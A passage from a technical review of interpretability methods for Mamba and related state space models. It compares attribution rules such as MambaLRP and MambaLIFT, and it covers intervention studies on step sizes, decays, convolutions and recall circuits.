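*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) assigns credit to the selection values instead of freezing them. It studies VMamba, an image classifier whose recurrence reads the image in four directions. The method compares the model's score for an image with its score for a reference, such as random noise, and divides the difference among all the quantities that changed. When two factors of a product change together, each receives credit for its own effect and half of the joint effect. If a step size and an input both rise from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3, and each receives 1.5. The step size receives credit from both the decay and the write.

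On 1,000 images, the residual stream carried the largest share of the credit, between 38% and 84%, around each of the smaller model's 14 blocks. Within the recurrent branch, the value stream's share was positive in every block, but the combined share of the step sizes, B and C was negative in nine. By this accounting, freezing the step sizes, B and C removes a contribution that often opposed the value stream's.

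However, the shares are a poor guide to what the selection values do. When Kakati and Puhan replaced a block's selection values with those from the reference, the change in the score had a rank correlation of only −0.09 with the credit they had assigned. The correlation for the value stream was 0.29. Any exact rule for dividing credit makes the shares add up to the total, but that evidently doesn't ensure that a share predicts the effect of an intervention.

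Layers are also hard to compare across architectures because one Mamba block can do what takes a transformer two layers. A transformer's induction head, for instance, depends on a head in the layer below. In the recall circuit of Koren and colleagues, the short convolution pairs neighbouring tokens, and the same block's B and C then extract keys and queries from the pairs. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports something similar in trained models. Its experiments corrupted a key in a recall task, then restored the original activations at the convolution's output. In the Mamba models that had learned the task to any real degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information, though usually to the next key instead of to its own value. A frozen analysis records the result of this step in the block's B and C, so the step is hidden even in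 a one-layer model.

### From "eat" to "hungry"

In the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, Ruggeri (2026) used replacement layers to trace a path through a trained Mamba. The post adapts transcoders, which researchers use to make a transformer's MLP layers easier to interpret. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce another layer's output while activating only a few hidden units, called features, at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable.

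A Mamba block has no separate MLP layer to replace, so Ruggeri trained a "MambaCoder" to imitate each whole block. As the post defines it, the MambaCoder predicts the block's output at a token from the residual stream at that token alone. The real block also uses its state, which holds information from earlier tokens. A MambaCoder can reproduce the state's contribution only if it is predictable from the residual stream at the current token, which in the first block is just the token's embedding. Ruggeri acknowledges that one can't tell from a feature whether its content came from earlier tokens or the current one, but considers this a minor problem in practice.

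To trace a feature back through an earlier block, the post returns to the real block and its frozen recurrence. Let f be the direction in the residual stream that activates the feature. In the notation used above, and with g_t for the recorded gate at the reading token, token s contributes

(fᵀ o_d) · g_t[d] · α^d_ts · x_s[d]

through channel d to the feature's input at token t. Ruggeri's printed formula differs from this in two ways, which the accompanying code may or may not share. Its product of decays starts at token s and not at the token after it. This understates strongly written tokens most of all: with A = −1 and a step size of 5, a token would receive less than 1% of its proper weight. The formula also leaves out the output projection and multiplies by the entry of f with the channel's number, although the entries of f refer to the residual stream and not to the block's internal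 channels.

To trace a direction through the convolution and the output gate, the post multiplies each channel of the direction by the ratio of that channel's value after the operation to its value before. For the gate, this is the same as freezing it, provided the analyst takes the ratio at the reading token. For the convolution, it is a much rougher approximation, because it attributes the contributions of the three preceding tokens to the current one. If a channel holds 0.1 at "eat" and the convolution raises it to 2 using the preceding tokens, "eat" gets a factor of 20.

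Ruggeri calls this a "brute approximation" that holds when the recurrence does most of the mixing between tokens. But on a synthetic task that required combining information from several tokens, *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) found that the convolution carried the information and the recurrence contributed nothing.

The test model had four layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Given the prompt "I'm so", it predicted words such as "excited" and "happy". Given "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", its top prediction was "hungry", and feature 3498 of the second block was strongly active at the last token. Switching this feature on artificially with the shorter prompt changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". In four sample stories generated with the feature switched on, the plots turned to dinners, baking and kitchens.

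The traced path starts at the embedding of "eat" and runs through channel 920 of the first block to the final token, where it activates feature 3498. It crosses only one recurrence, because the MambaCoder replaces the second block. The example therefore doesn't test the product of two hidden attention matrices, which is what makes path expansion through several layers difficult.

The experiment gives good evidence that feature 3498 influences the prediction, but much weaker evidence that the traced path is what activates it. Ruggeri reports a score of 0.22 for the step through channel 920, but not what share of the feature's total input this represents, or how accurately the MambaCoders reproduce the blocks they replace. The post covers one feature and one traced prompt in a very small model. Because the weights are frozen, the analysis can't explain why channel 920 still held "eat" at the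 end of the prompt. Ruggeri also doesn't report a direct test of the path, such as ablating channel 920 and checking whether the feature still activates on the sentence about breakfast.

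## Explaining predictions with the selection values treated as constants

A model with 10^159 paths has too many to list, but computing their sum takes little work. Once every block is linear, the dot product of a token's embedding with the gradient of a logit in the frozen model equals the combined contribution of all paths from that token to that logit. One backward pass gives this number for every token in the text. Apart from biases, the numbers add up to the logit, so they can serve as attributions. Researchers applied the same idea to LSTMs several years before Mamba appeared.

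### Signals and gates in the LSTM

The method they adapted, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes a model's output score backwards through the network. Each unit divides the share it received, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, and the parts must add up to the whole. This is easy for a weighted sum, because each input can take the part of the sum it supplied. But an LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. If a gate of 0.5 turns a signal of 4 into 2, it isn't clear how much of the 2 the gate should receive.

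Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four rules for dividing a product's relevance. The one they recommend for standard LSTMs gives all of it to the signal and none to the gate. Their informal reason is that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. Their mathematical reason treats the relevance as a function of the two numbers that go into the gate and the signal,

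R(z_g, z_s) = σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · c

with c constant, and expands this function around a nearby point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every such point has z_s = 0. There the gate's first-order term contains the factor tanh(0) and vanishes, while the signal's term is σ(z_g) · z_s · c. For a signal without the tanh, that is all of the relevance. With the tanh it is only approximately right, because tanh flattens out for large inputs.

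This argument applies to only half of Mamba's selection values. Step sizes and decays are always positive, so they behave like the LSTM's gates. The write and read vectors, B and C, are linear functions of the value stream, and their entries can be zero or negative. An expansion could therefore start from a point where B or C is zero, and it would then attribute part of the prediction to them.

In an LSTM's memory cell, the rule gives older content a relevance proportional to that content times the product of all later forget gates. A frozen Mamba layer weights an earlier token in the same way, with decays in place of forget gates. To get a formula this simple, Arras and colleagues had to assume that the stored content doesn't depend on the network's previous output, an assumption that is unnecessary for Mamba's recurrence.

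They tested the rules on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five sentiment classes, removing up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. If the model had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the most relevant words first, which should quickly make the model fail. Signal-takes-all did about as well here as occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time and measures how the output changes. The other three rules did hardly better than removing words at random.

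A second test used LSTMs with a single memory cell, trained to add two numbers from a longer sequence. Each number's relevance should be proportional to its value. Under signal-takes-all, the correlation between relevance and value was above 0.999 for both numbers. When gate and signal each received half the relevance, it was 0.29 for the earlier number and 0.51 for the later one. Signal-takes-all also passed a subtraction version of this test, which occlusion failed. The results got worse in LSTMs with more memory cells, and Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates of these larger networks also stored the numbers.

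The signal-takes-all rule can miss inputs that affect a prediction only through a gate, as Arras and colleagues showed with a small game. An agent earns a reward for each coin it collects, but only after it has picked up a moneybag. They trained a modified LSTM, without forget and output gates, to predict the total reward, then attributed its prediction to events in the game. Signal-takes-all assigned relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, although the network had stored the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Rules that pass some relevance through the gates did detect the moneybag. Holding Mamba's selection values fixed would similarly miss a token that matters only because it changes a later layer's step sizes.

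### Detaching Ā, B̄ and C

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to Mamba. They started from gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the live model, then looked for operations that fail to conserve relevance and found three: the SiLU function, the selective recurrence and the output gate.

In the recurrence, let θ_t stand for the selection values at token t and f for the explained logit. The relevance entering and leaving one step then differs by a residual of the form

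ε = (∂f/∂θ_t) (∂θ_t/∂x_t) x_t

plus a similar term that comes from how they arrange the read vector. The residual is the part of the token's influence that runs through the selection values. In a layer such as S4, whose parameters don't depend on the input, ∂θ_t/∂x_t is zero and so is the residual. MambaLRP gets the same result by detaching Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t: the software still uses their values, but treats them as constants when it computes gradients.

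The three-token layer from earlier, whose output was 4.5 ln 2, shows the difference. With only the write and read vectors fixed, gradient × input gives the tokens scores of 1, 3.65 and 2.27 times ln 2, which sum to 6.92 ln 2, about 1.5 times the output. With the step sizes and decays detached as well, the scores are 0.5, 2 and 2 times ln 2, which sum to the output.

Scores that add up correctly can still mislead. Both methods give the third token a large positive score, even though setting its input to zero would raise the output from 4.5 ln 2 to 5 ln 2. The output would rise because the token's decay would disappear along with its contribution.

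For the SiLU, MambaLRP records the factor σ(z) and holds it constant, as in the whole-block matrix of Wolf and colleagues. The output gate needs something else. After the first two fixes, the recurrence's output z_A and the gate z_B are both linear in the block's input, so their product is quadratic and gradient × input returns exactly twice the right amount. (For y = x², the gradient is 2x, and multiplying it by x gives 2y.) Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by treating half of the product as a constant:

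y = 0.5 · z_A z_B + 0.5 · [z_A z_B]_constant

Each branch then receives half of the relevance. An equal split did badly in the LSTM tests, probably because an LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate at every token. Ten such splits leave the stored content with about a thousandth of its relevance, which would also explain why the results were worse for the earlier of the two numbers. MambaLRP splits relevance only at the output gate, once per block, and treats the selection values in the recurrence as constants.

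The half-and-half rule is compatible with path expansion. An analyst can give the frozen block two branches, each with weight one half. The first passes the value stream through the recurrence and multiplies the result by the recorded gate. The second multiplies the gate's own input by the recorded output of the recurrence. Both are linear, and on the recorded input they add up to the original output. The second branch moves no information between tokens, but it preserves the current token's effect on which channels get through, which a fully frozen gate removes.

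### Deletion scores

To test the method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues deleted words or image patches step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They tracked the logit of the class the model originally predicted. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. With a good ranking, the logit falls early in the first run and late in the second, so the score is high. A random ranking scores about zero.

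They fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text classification datasets, and also used a small vision Mamba. The table shows some of the results, and those for its two text datasets are from the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.106 | −0.634 | −0.018 |
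| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 1.065 | 1.217 |
| Hidden-attention rollout | 0.431 | 1.076 | 2.427 |
| Hidden-attention attribution | 0.626 | 3.006 | 2.676 |
| Basic LRP | 0.961 | 3.456 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 4.234 | 4.715 |

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line from a blank input to the real one. The two hidden-attention methods come from Ali and colleagues. Rollout combines the hidden attention matrices of successive layers, and attribution also weights them by gradients. Basic LRP treats the normalization denominators as constants but uses none of MambaLRP's three special rules.

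MambaLRP had the highest score on every dataset and at every model size. With optimised code, it took 0.03 seconds to explain one prediction of the smallest model, compared with 0.97 seconds for Integrated Gradients. The hidden-attention scores for text deserve some caution, because no code for language models was available and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own.

On text, most of the gain over gradient × input comes from freezing the normalization denominators. That step alone raises the film-review score from −0.106 to 0.961, and the three special rules add another 0.287. On ImageNet, the three rules matter much more.

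Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed or replaced the rules one at a time, using the smallest language model for the film reviews.

| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without any gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate fully frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without detaching Ā, B̄ and C | 0.577 | 0.144 |

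They conclude that detaching the selection values is the most important of the three rules. The size of the effect is somewhat misleading, though, because basic LRP, which uses none of the rules, scores 2.548 on ImageNet, far above the 0.144 of the version with only the other two. The rules evidently interact, and applying only some of them can be worse than applying none.

The row for the fully frozen gate matters most for path expansion, because freezing the gate is the simplest way to make a Mamba block linear. This method scores about a fifth lower than the half-and-half rule on film reviews and about a quarter lower on ImageNet. It also scores lower than using no gate rule, although freezing the gate conserves relevance and using no rule doubles it. Freezing the gate discards one of the two routes by which a token affects the output, while doubling every token's relevance leaves the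 tokens in the same order. So conservation cannot be the whole reason for MambaLRP's success.

In one use of MambaLRP, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba had to find a passkey, 6300, in a long filler text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the right answer, but MambaLRP traced the second part of the number, "300", to the room rather than the passkey. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted this as successful retrieval. Changing the room number and rerunning the model would directly test whether the answer depended on it.

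### Why MambaLRP fails a copying test

Pitorro and Treviso judged MambaLRP much less favourably. They trained small models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator, then checked whether each method's map of token interactions showed the expected pattern. Their reference map marks three neighbouring diagonals, which link each copied token to its original and to the tokens next to that original. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked pair of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked pair. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5.

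| Method, on Mamba-1 | AUC | Recall at K | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTIM, vector lengths | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Hidden-attention attribution | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The deletion test measures how a ranking of the inputs relates to the model's output. The copying test instead compares a map with a pattern the researchers expect, and its score doesn't involve intervening on the model. If a model solved part of the task in some other way, a method that faithfully showed this would score lower.

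The maps also cover different parts of the model. Pitorro and Treviso took the maps at the layer where copying appears, which is the fourth in Mamba-1. LaTIM's vector lengths and the hidden attention matrices describe what moves between tokens within that layer, whether or not later layers use it. MambaLRP carries relevance back from an output score, so its map also depends on the later layers. This helps when identifying which tokens the prediction depended on, but is a disadvantage when the reference map shows a single layer's routing.

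MambaLRP's AUC of 0.40 is worse than chance, even though its recall shows that its highest-scoring pairs include about as many correct ones as hidden attention's do. The low AUC must therefore come from pairs lower in the ranking. Negative scores might be responsible. If MambaLRP gives a copied token a negative score because the token lowered the chosen score, that token ranks below all the irrelevant tokens with scores near zero. LaTIM's scores are vector lengths, which are never negative, so it doesn't have this problem.

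Word alignment in translation gives a fairer comparison, because there Pitorro and Treviso separate methods that cover the whole model from those that describe one layer. For the smaller Mamba-1, tested against hand-made German–English alignments, MambaLRP had an error of 0.50, against 0.68 for the version of LaTIM that combines all layers. MambaLRP also had the lower error in the other five comparisons, mostly by a small margin. LaTIM's vector lengths had an error of 0.46, but this figure is for the best single layer. Hidden attention, which had clearly beaten MambaLRP at copying, had an error of 0.84 even at its best layer.

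Neither set of comparisons includes Wolf and colleagues' whole-block matrix, and their results on outlining objects can't be compared with any of these scores.

### Giving the selection values a share

The methods of Liang and colleagues and of Kakati and Puhan can attribute part of a prediction to the selection values. They compare the real input with a reference and split joint effects equally.

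In the three-token layer, suppose the reference sets the second input to zero. This lowers the live output by 1.5 ln 2, but the token's attribution in the frozen layer is 2 ln 2. An equal split assigns ln 2 to the value stream and ln 2 to the step size for its part in writing the token. The step size also receives −0.5 ln 2 because it made the first token decay. The three parts add up to 1.5 ln 2, the true effect of the change.

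DeltaTrace, a method by Liang and colleagues, uses a reference in which end-of-sequence markers replace the tokens under study. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, it computes slopes for the values, keys, queries, decay and write strength. The layer chains several products, so the credit each factor receives depends on which factor changes first. DeltaTrace therefore computes the credit in two opposite orders and averages the results.

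The researchers tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, using 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. They compared it on this model only with FlashTrace, which traces long responses back to their sources. In the deletion test, where lower is better, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on nine of the 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, for example, DeltaTrace scored 0.264 and FlashTrace 0.378. When the model had to look up eight keys at once, DeltaTrace did worse, scoring 0.403 to FlashTrace's 0.370. In a multi-step question-answering task, DeltaTrace's highest-ranked sentences included every supporting fact in 95.8% of examples, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace.

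These results don't isolate the benefit of assigning credit to the gates, because the main results include neither MambaLRP nor a version of DeltaTrace with its gates held fixed. The deletion test may also favour DeltaTrace, since it replaces tokens with end-of-sequence markers, as DeltaTrace's reference does. The test of retrieving supporting facts doesn't have this problem, because annotators determine the right answer.

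Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT directly with a frozen method, MambaLRP, which they adapted to VMamba. They tested both on 1,000 held-out images with the same kind of deletion score as in the MambaLRP experiments. When they replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller model; on the larger model, the scores were 3.81 and 3.72. Both differences were statistically significant. When they blurred the pixels instead, MambaLIFT's advantage shrank, and they claim only that it was no worse on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger one.

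Kakati and Puhan's tuning runs suggest that even this modest gain has little to do with the selection values. In the comparison above, MambaLIFT averages its explanations over four reference images of random noise. On a separate set of 1,000 images, it scored 4.10 with noise references but only 3.83 with a single reference image in the mean colour, although it assigned a share of the prediction to the selection values in both cases. MambaLRP scored 3.85 on that set. Integrated Gradients, which has no special rule for selection values, rose from 0.32 to 2.52 when they switched its reference from the mean colour to noise. The treatment of ordinary convolutions also mattered more than that of the selection values. A rule that strengthens contributions with the same sign as the convolution's output raised MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85.

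Methods that compare an input with a reference require a choice of reference, which frozen methods don't. MambaLIFT's scores add up to the measured difference for any reference image, but its maps for a mean-colour and a black reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11. MambaLIFT also requires a rule for dividing joint effects between factors. When Kakati and Puhan assigned each joint effect to the factor that changed last, the scores still added up, but their rank correlation with the scores from an equal split was about 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the order in which the factors changed.

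MambaLIFT is also slow. It took 3.2 seconds per image even when it processed the four references together, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, though much of this time is due to high-precision arithmetic. VMamba is in any case a limited test of the question, because the versions in this experiment have a state of one number per channel and no output gate.

### Locating circuits in transformers

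A similar choice arises in transformers. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) divide the credit in each attention head among the values, queries and keys, with weights that sum to one. They divide credit between the two branches of a gated MLP in the same way. They compared their method with several others, including DePass, which passes each component's contribution forward through an otherwise frozen network.

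The test measures the probability of the correct answer after deleting the top-ranked tokens, and again after keeping only those tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues' method had a combined score of 28.1 for completing factual statements, against 16.3 for DePass. For questions about a given paragraph, the scores were 74.8 and 59.2. But averaging the attention weights reached 72.4 on those questions, so the more elaborate division of credit added little there. The method also loses exact conservation, because it uses an approximation of the softmax that keeps the gradients stable.

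The best evidence for freezing comes from a different task, finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) froze Llama 3.1 8B much as MambaLRP freezes a Mamba. They held the attention patterns, normalization denominators and SiLU factors constant, and used the half-and-half rule for the products in gated MLPs. This method, called RelP, scores every neuron in one backward pass.

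Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject–verb agreement. For example, the model had to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb. They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the MLP neurons and select a circuit, which they evaluated on 40 new pairs. For the evaluation, they ran the original model with nothing frozen and replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation. If the circuit is good, the model should still prefer the right verb, and it should lose that preference when the circuit is removed instead.

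About 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect score on both measures. RelP needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, although Integrated Gradients used ten backward passes. RelP also ranked first among attribution methods on a separate benchmark for locating mechanisms.

Because the final test ran on the live model, these results show that a frozen model can be used to find components that matter in the live one. However, they concern MLP neurons in a transformer, and subject–verb agreement is a task that suits frozen attention. Changing a noun from singular to plural changes the information the model must carry to the verb, but hardly changes which positions it must attend to.

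## What happens when the selection values are changed

Deleting words from a prompt, as the attribution tests do, changes the value stream and the selection values together, so it can't show how much of a prediction depends on selection. To measure that, researchers have to change the weights, step sizes or decays inside the recurrence directly. Several groups have done so, and their results don't all agree.

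### Cutting the links between tokens

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut the link from token j to token i by setting the entry α_ij of the hidden attention matrix to zero in every channel or head of a layer. They let the rest of the model run normally. The method comes from work on transformers, where it zeroes attention weights. Information can cross from one token to another in any of several neighbouring layers, so they cut a link in nine consecutive layers at once and slide this window up through the model.

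In the factual recall task, a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" gives a subject and a relation, and the model must supply the missing attribute. The main comparison covers Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that every model completes correctly.

Cutting the links from the subject to the last token lowered the probability of the right answer in all of these models, and the drop was largest in layers somewhat past the middle. Other links mattered differently in the two architectures. GPT-2 depended on the relation words in its earliest layers, and the Mamba models in their later ones. GPT-2 also relied on the first token of the prompt, but the Mamba models hardly did. The patterns in Llama 3 and Mistral, two other transformer families, also differed from Mamba's.

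In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

The experiment shows that the recurrence carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt, and roughly at what depth. It is only weak evidence that selection picked out the subject, because setting α_ij to zero would also stop an S4 layer, which has no selection, from passing on the token's information. A test of selection would have to keep the connection between the two positions but stop its weight from varying with the text.

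Endy and colleagues also cut the subject's links in only some channels, which they sorted by how fast the learned matrix A makes them decay. Cutting the links in the slowest third had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. Facts about the subject evidently travel through the slow channels. But A is a fixed weight, so the channels were sorted by the part of the decay that selection can't change.

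In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) sorted channels by their decays on an actual text, which do depend on selection. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B a list of sentences like "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." and asked it to complete "Mike likes". The model recalled the first and last items best and the middle ones worst. For each channel, they multiplied the decays from the second token to the end of the list. They classed a channel as long-term memory if this product was at least 0.7 in more than 70% of its state entries.

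They then set the decays of these channels to zero at the first sentence, in the three layers with the most such channels. A zero decay erases whatever the channel held before. Recall of the first item dropped sharply, while the same intervention on an equal number of random channels left it largely intact. They also found the effect in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, although it was weaker there for lists of 32 sentences.

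This supports the view that decays determine what survives to the end of a text. However, the comparison with random channels is slightly biased toward this view, because most random channels have probably lost the first sentence by the end of the list, so erasing it from them early can't do much harm.

Airlangga and colleagues also measured step sizes in sequences of 64 tokens in which one token recurred at regular intervals. The average step size was smaller when the token recurred more often. They suggest that this could explain why the model recalls the middle of a list worse when every sentence uses the same verb, but they did not test the explanation by changing the step sizes.

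### Step sizes at boundary tokens

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang changed Mamba's step sizes. They studied the state sink, their term for Mamba's unusually large step sizes at boundary tokens, such as the marker that begins a text and the line breaks within it. The name comes from the attention sink, the tendency of transformer heads to attend heavily to the first token.

They used this signature to select units. A channel or head counts as a specialist for the beginning-of-text marker if its softplus input averages at least 0.5 higher on that marker than on ordinary tokens, and no other kind of boundary token has the same effect. About 29% of the channels in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 qualified, but only 5% of the heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

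Jiang and Zhang then intervened on the specialists in all layers and measured how much the model's loss rose, in nats. A rise of one nat means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7. In each cell below, the first number is for the eight tokens after the beginning-of-text marker, and the second is for positions where the next token is a line break.

| Model | Step size zeroed (in Mamba-2, only its input) | Step size set to its median | Output silenced |
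|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 / 0.93 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 1.15 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 3.03 | 1.87 / 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 / −0.08 | 0.09 / −0.03 | 1.49 / 3.74 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 1.73 / 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, neither change to the step sizes moved the loss by more than 0.16 nats, which corresponds to a change of about 15% in the probability of the correct token. Silencing the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, and an increase of 7.3 nats cuts that probability by a factor of about 1,500. Mamba-2 therefore depends heavily on these heads, but very little on whether their step sizes follow the text. In Mamba-1, changing the step sizes raised the loss by as much as 3 nats.

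The first column exaggerates this difference between the architectures because the intervention differs between them. In Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang set only the text-dependent input to the softplus to zero. The learned bias still produces a positive step size, so the head keeps writing and forgetting at a constant rate. In Mamba-1, they set the step size itself to zero. A channel then writes nothing and forgets nothing, so if the step size is zero at every token, the state stays empty and only the learned multiple of the current input gets through. In that case, the intervention removes the recurrence almost as completely as silencing the output does, which would explain why the two columns are so similar for the tokens after the marker.

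Setting the step size to its median is a fairer comparison, because the layer keeps working while its step sizes stop varying. Mamba-1 still lost more than Mamba-2, but the margin was modest after the marker. The 3.03 nats for line breaks in the larger Mamba-1 need some caution, because the same number of randomly chosen channels sometimes had a larger effect there than the specialists did. Jiang and Zhang therefore limit their conclusion about Mamba-1's step sizes to the tokens after the marker.

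The results in the last column can't separate the output gate's role from that of the signal it multiplies. Jiang and Zhang silenced the units in two ways, one of which was to set the output gate to zero, and the results were identical in every case. In Mamba-1, they also replaced the specialists' output gate with a constant. Relative to random channels, this raised the loss after the marker by 26.6 nats in the small model and 19.9 in the large one, compared with 3.8 and 2.1 for silencing. They consider this consistent with an effect that works through selection, but the output gate isn't a selection value, and the result could just as well mean that a wrong gate lets harmful signals through.

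For Mamba-2, the study weakens the view that step sizes do the routing, at least in these heads. Selection could still do the routing through the heads' read and write vectors, which still depended on the text.

It also weakens a common way of finding the units that do the routing. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang formed a second set from the 254 heads with the highest activations, only 13 of which were specialists. Silencing this set raised the loss after the marker by 2.40 nats more than silencing random heads did, compared with 1.70 for the specialists. Removing the shared heads from both sets left some of the effect. Large step sizes at the marker therefore identify heads that affect the loss, but many other heads affect it just as much.

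The specialists are important for retrieval too. When a fact was hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 each retrieved it in 30 of 30 trials, but in none without their specialists. Removing one random set of the same size did no harm. Again, the intervention silenced the units' output, so it doesn't show that their step sizes were responsible. The same applies to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which improved Mamba's benchmark scores by rescaling "delta-sensitive" activations without changing the step-size computation.

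### Recall through the short convolution

To recall a value by its key, a model must first link the two, then look up that link when the key appears again. In a transformer's induction circuit, attention does both. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba uses a similar mechanism, implemented slightly differently, and experiments on recall show that a large part of this computation can happen outside the recurrence.

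In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models on lists of 32 key–value pairs followed by one of the keys. They corrupted that key where it first appeared in the list, which made the models fail. They then restored the original activations at a single position, just before the second layer.

Restoring the value's position brought the right answer back in transformers, because the first layer had already attached the key to the value, but it had no effect in Mamba. Restoring the final position worked in nearly all the successful Mamba models, so their first block must already have found the answer by itself. The largest Mamba gave the right value an average probability of 90.3%, compared with 100% for the transformer.

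One-block Mamba models learned the task when their short convolution covered at least two tokens, and failed when it covered only one or when the researchers removed it. The same team's tests inside the block, described earlier, confirmed that the convolution moves the key's information to a neighbouring token, so the recurrence only has to retrieve it.

A second task used text generated from a random grammar, with keys separated from their values by varying distances. Mamba did not need the convolution here, and without it the widest model still assigned the right answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the value's position now worked, as it does in a transformer. One recurrence had learned to attach the key to the value, and the next had learned to retrieve the value.

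The convolution's filter is the same for every text, so in an ordinary Mamba the first half of the induction circuit involves no selection. But the second task shows that selective recurrences can learn both halves. That task is also closer to natural language, where related words are often not adjacent.

A pretrained model also uses its convolution to move information. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied prompts that name three people. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and Lauren and Isaac then give someone a necklace. The prompt ends just before the recipient's name, and the model should predict "Lucas". The 370-million-parameter Mamba gets about 96% of such prompts right.

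To find out which layers move the names, the researchers gave every layer's convolution inputs from a prompt with different names, so no layer could pass the correct names between tokens. They then restored layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy was back at about 90%. Every final set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, out of 48, and layer 39 was always restored first.

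Within layer 39, they corrupted each part of the convolution's filter separately. The part that mattered reads one token back, at the position just after a name. The layer therefore stores each name one position late. (In this model, the part that reads three tokens back is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so its convolution covers three tokens instead of four.)

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also changed the model's answer by editing the vector that enters layer 39's recurrence after each name. They first averaged this vector over 50 to 100 prompts per name and position. On a new prompt, they subtracted the average for the original name and added the average for another. The model then scored the other name higher in more than 95% of cases. This suggests that the layer stores names in a simple additive form, which path expansion can follow.

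However, the selection values in Mamba-1 depend on the value stream, so exchanging the names also changed the selection values. The result is therefore not clean evidence against selection. Repeating the exchange with the original selection values held fixed would show whether the value stream alone is enough to produce it.

Selection might also determine when the model outputs the name. Layer 39 passes on the relevant information almost only at the final token. In a reduced version of the model that kept only the most important connections, removing all the connections from layer 39 at earlier positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Either the read vector or the output gate could delay the name until the final token, but the experiments don't separate the two.

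The one-position shift makes Mamba Knockout results harder to interpret. If a layer stores a name at the following token, cutting that token's links removes it, but cutting the name's own links doesn't. Endy and colleagues found that the later layers of Mamba, but not of GPT-2, depend on relation words. Some of this dependence may therefore be on information about the subject. They acknowledge that their method can't explain what the convolution does.

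### Read and write vectors as addresses

Once the convolution has brought a key and its value together, the recurrence still has to find the right pair among many. Koren and colleagues worked out how B and C can do this in their simplified linear Mamba, which has no step sizes, decays or output gate. They describe the two vectors as hashed keys and queries. A hash function turns an item from a large set into a short code that serves as its address. The circuit has four steps:

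1. The convolution places the previous token's embedding next to the current one's.
2. When a value arrives, W_B compresses the previous token, which is the key, into the write vector B. The layer stores the value at that address.
3. When the key returns as a query, W_C compresses it in the same way, so the read vector C closely matches the stored B.
4. The product C · B is close to 1 for the matching pair and close to 0 for the others. The output is the right value plus some noise from the rest.

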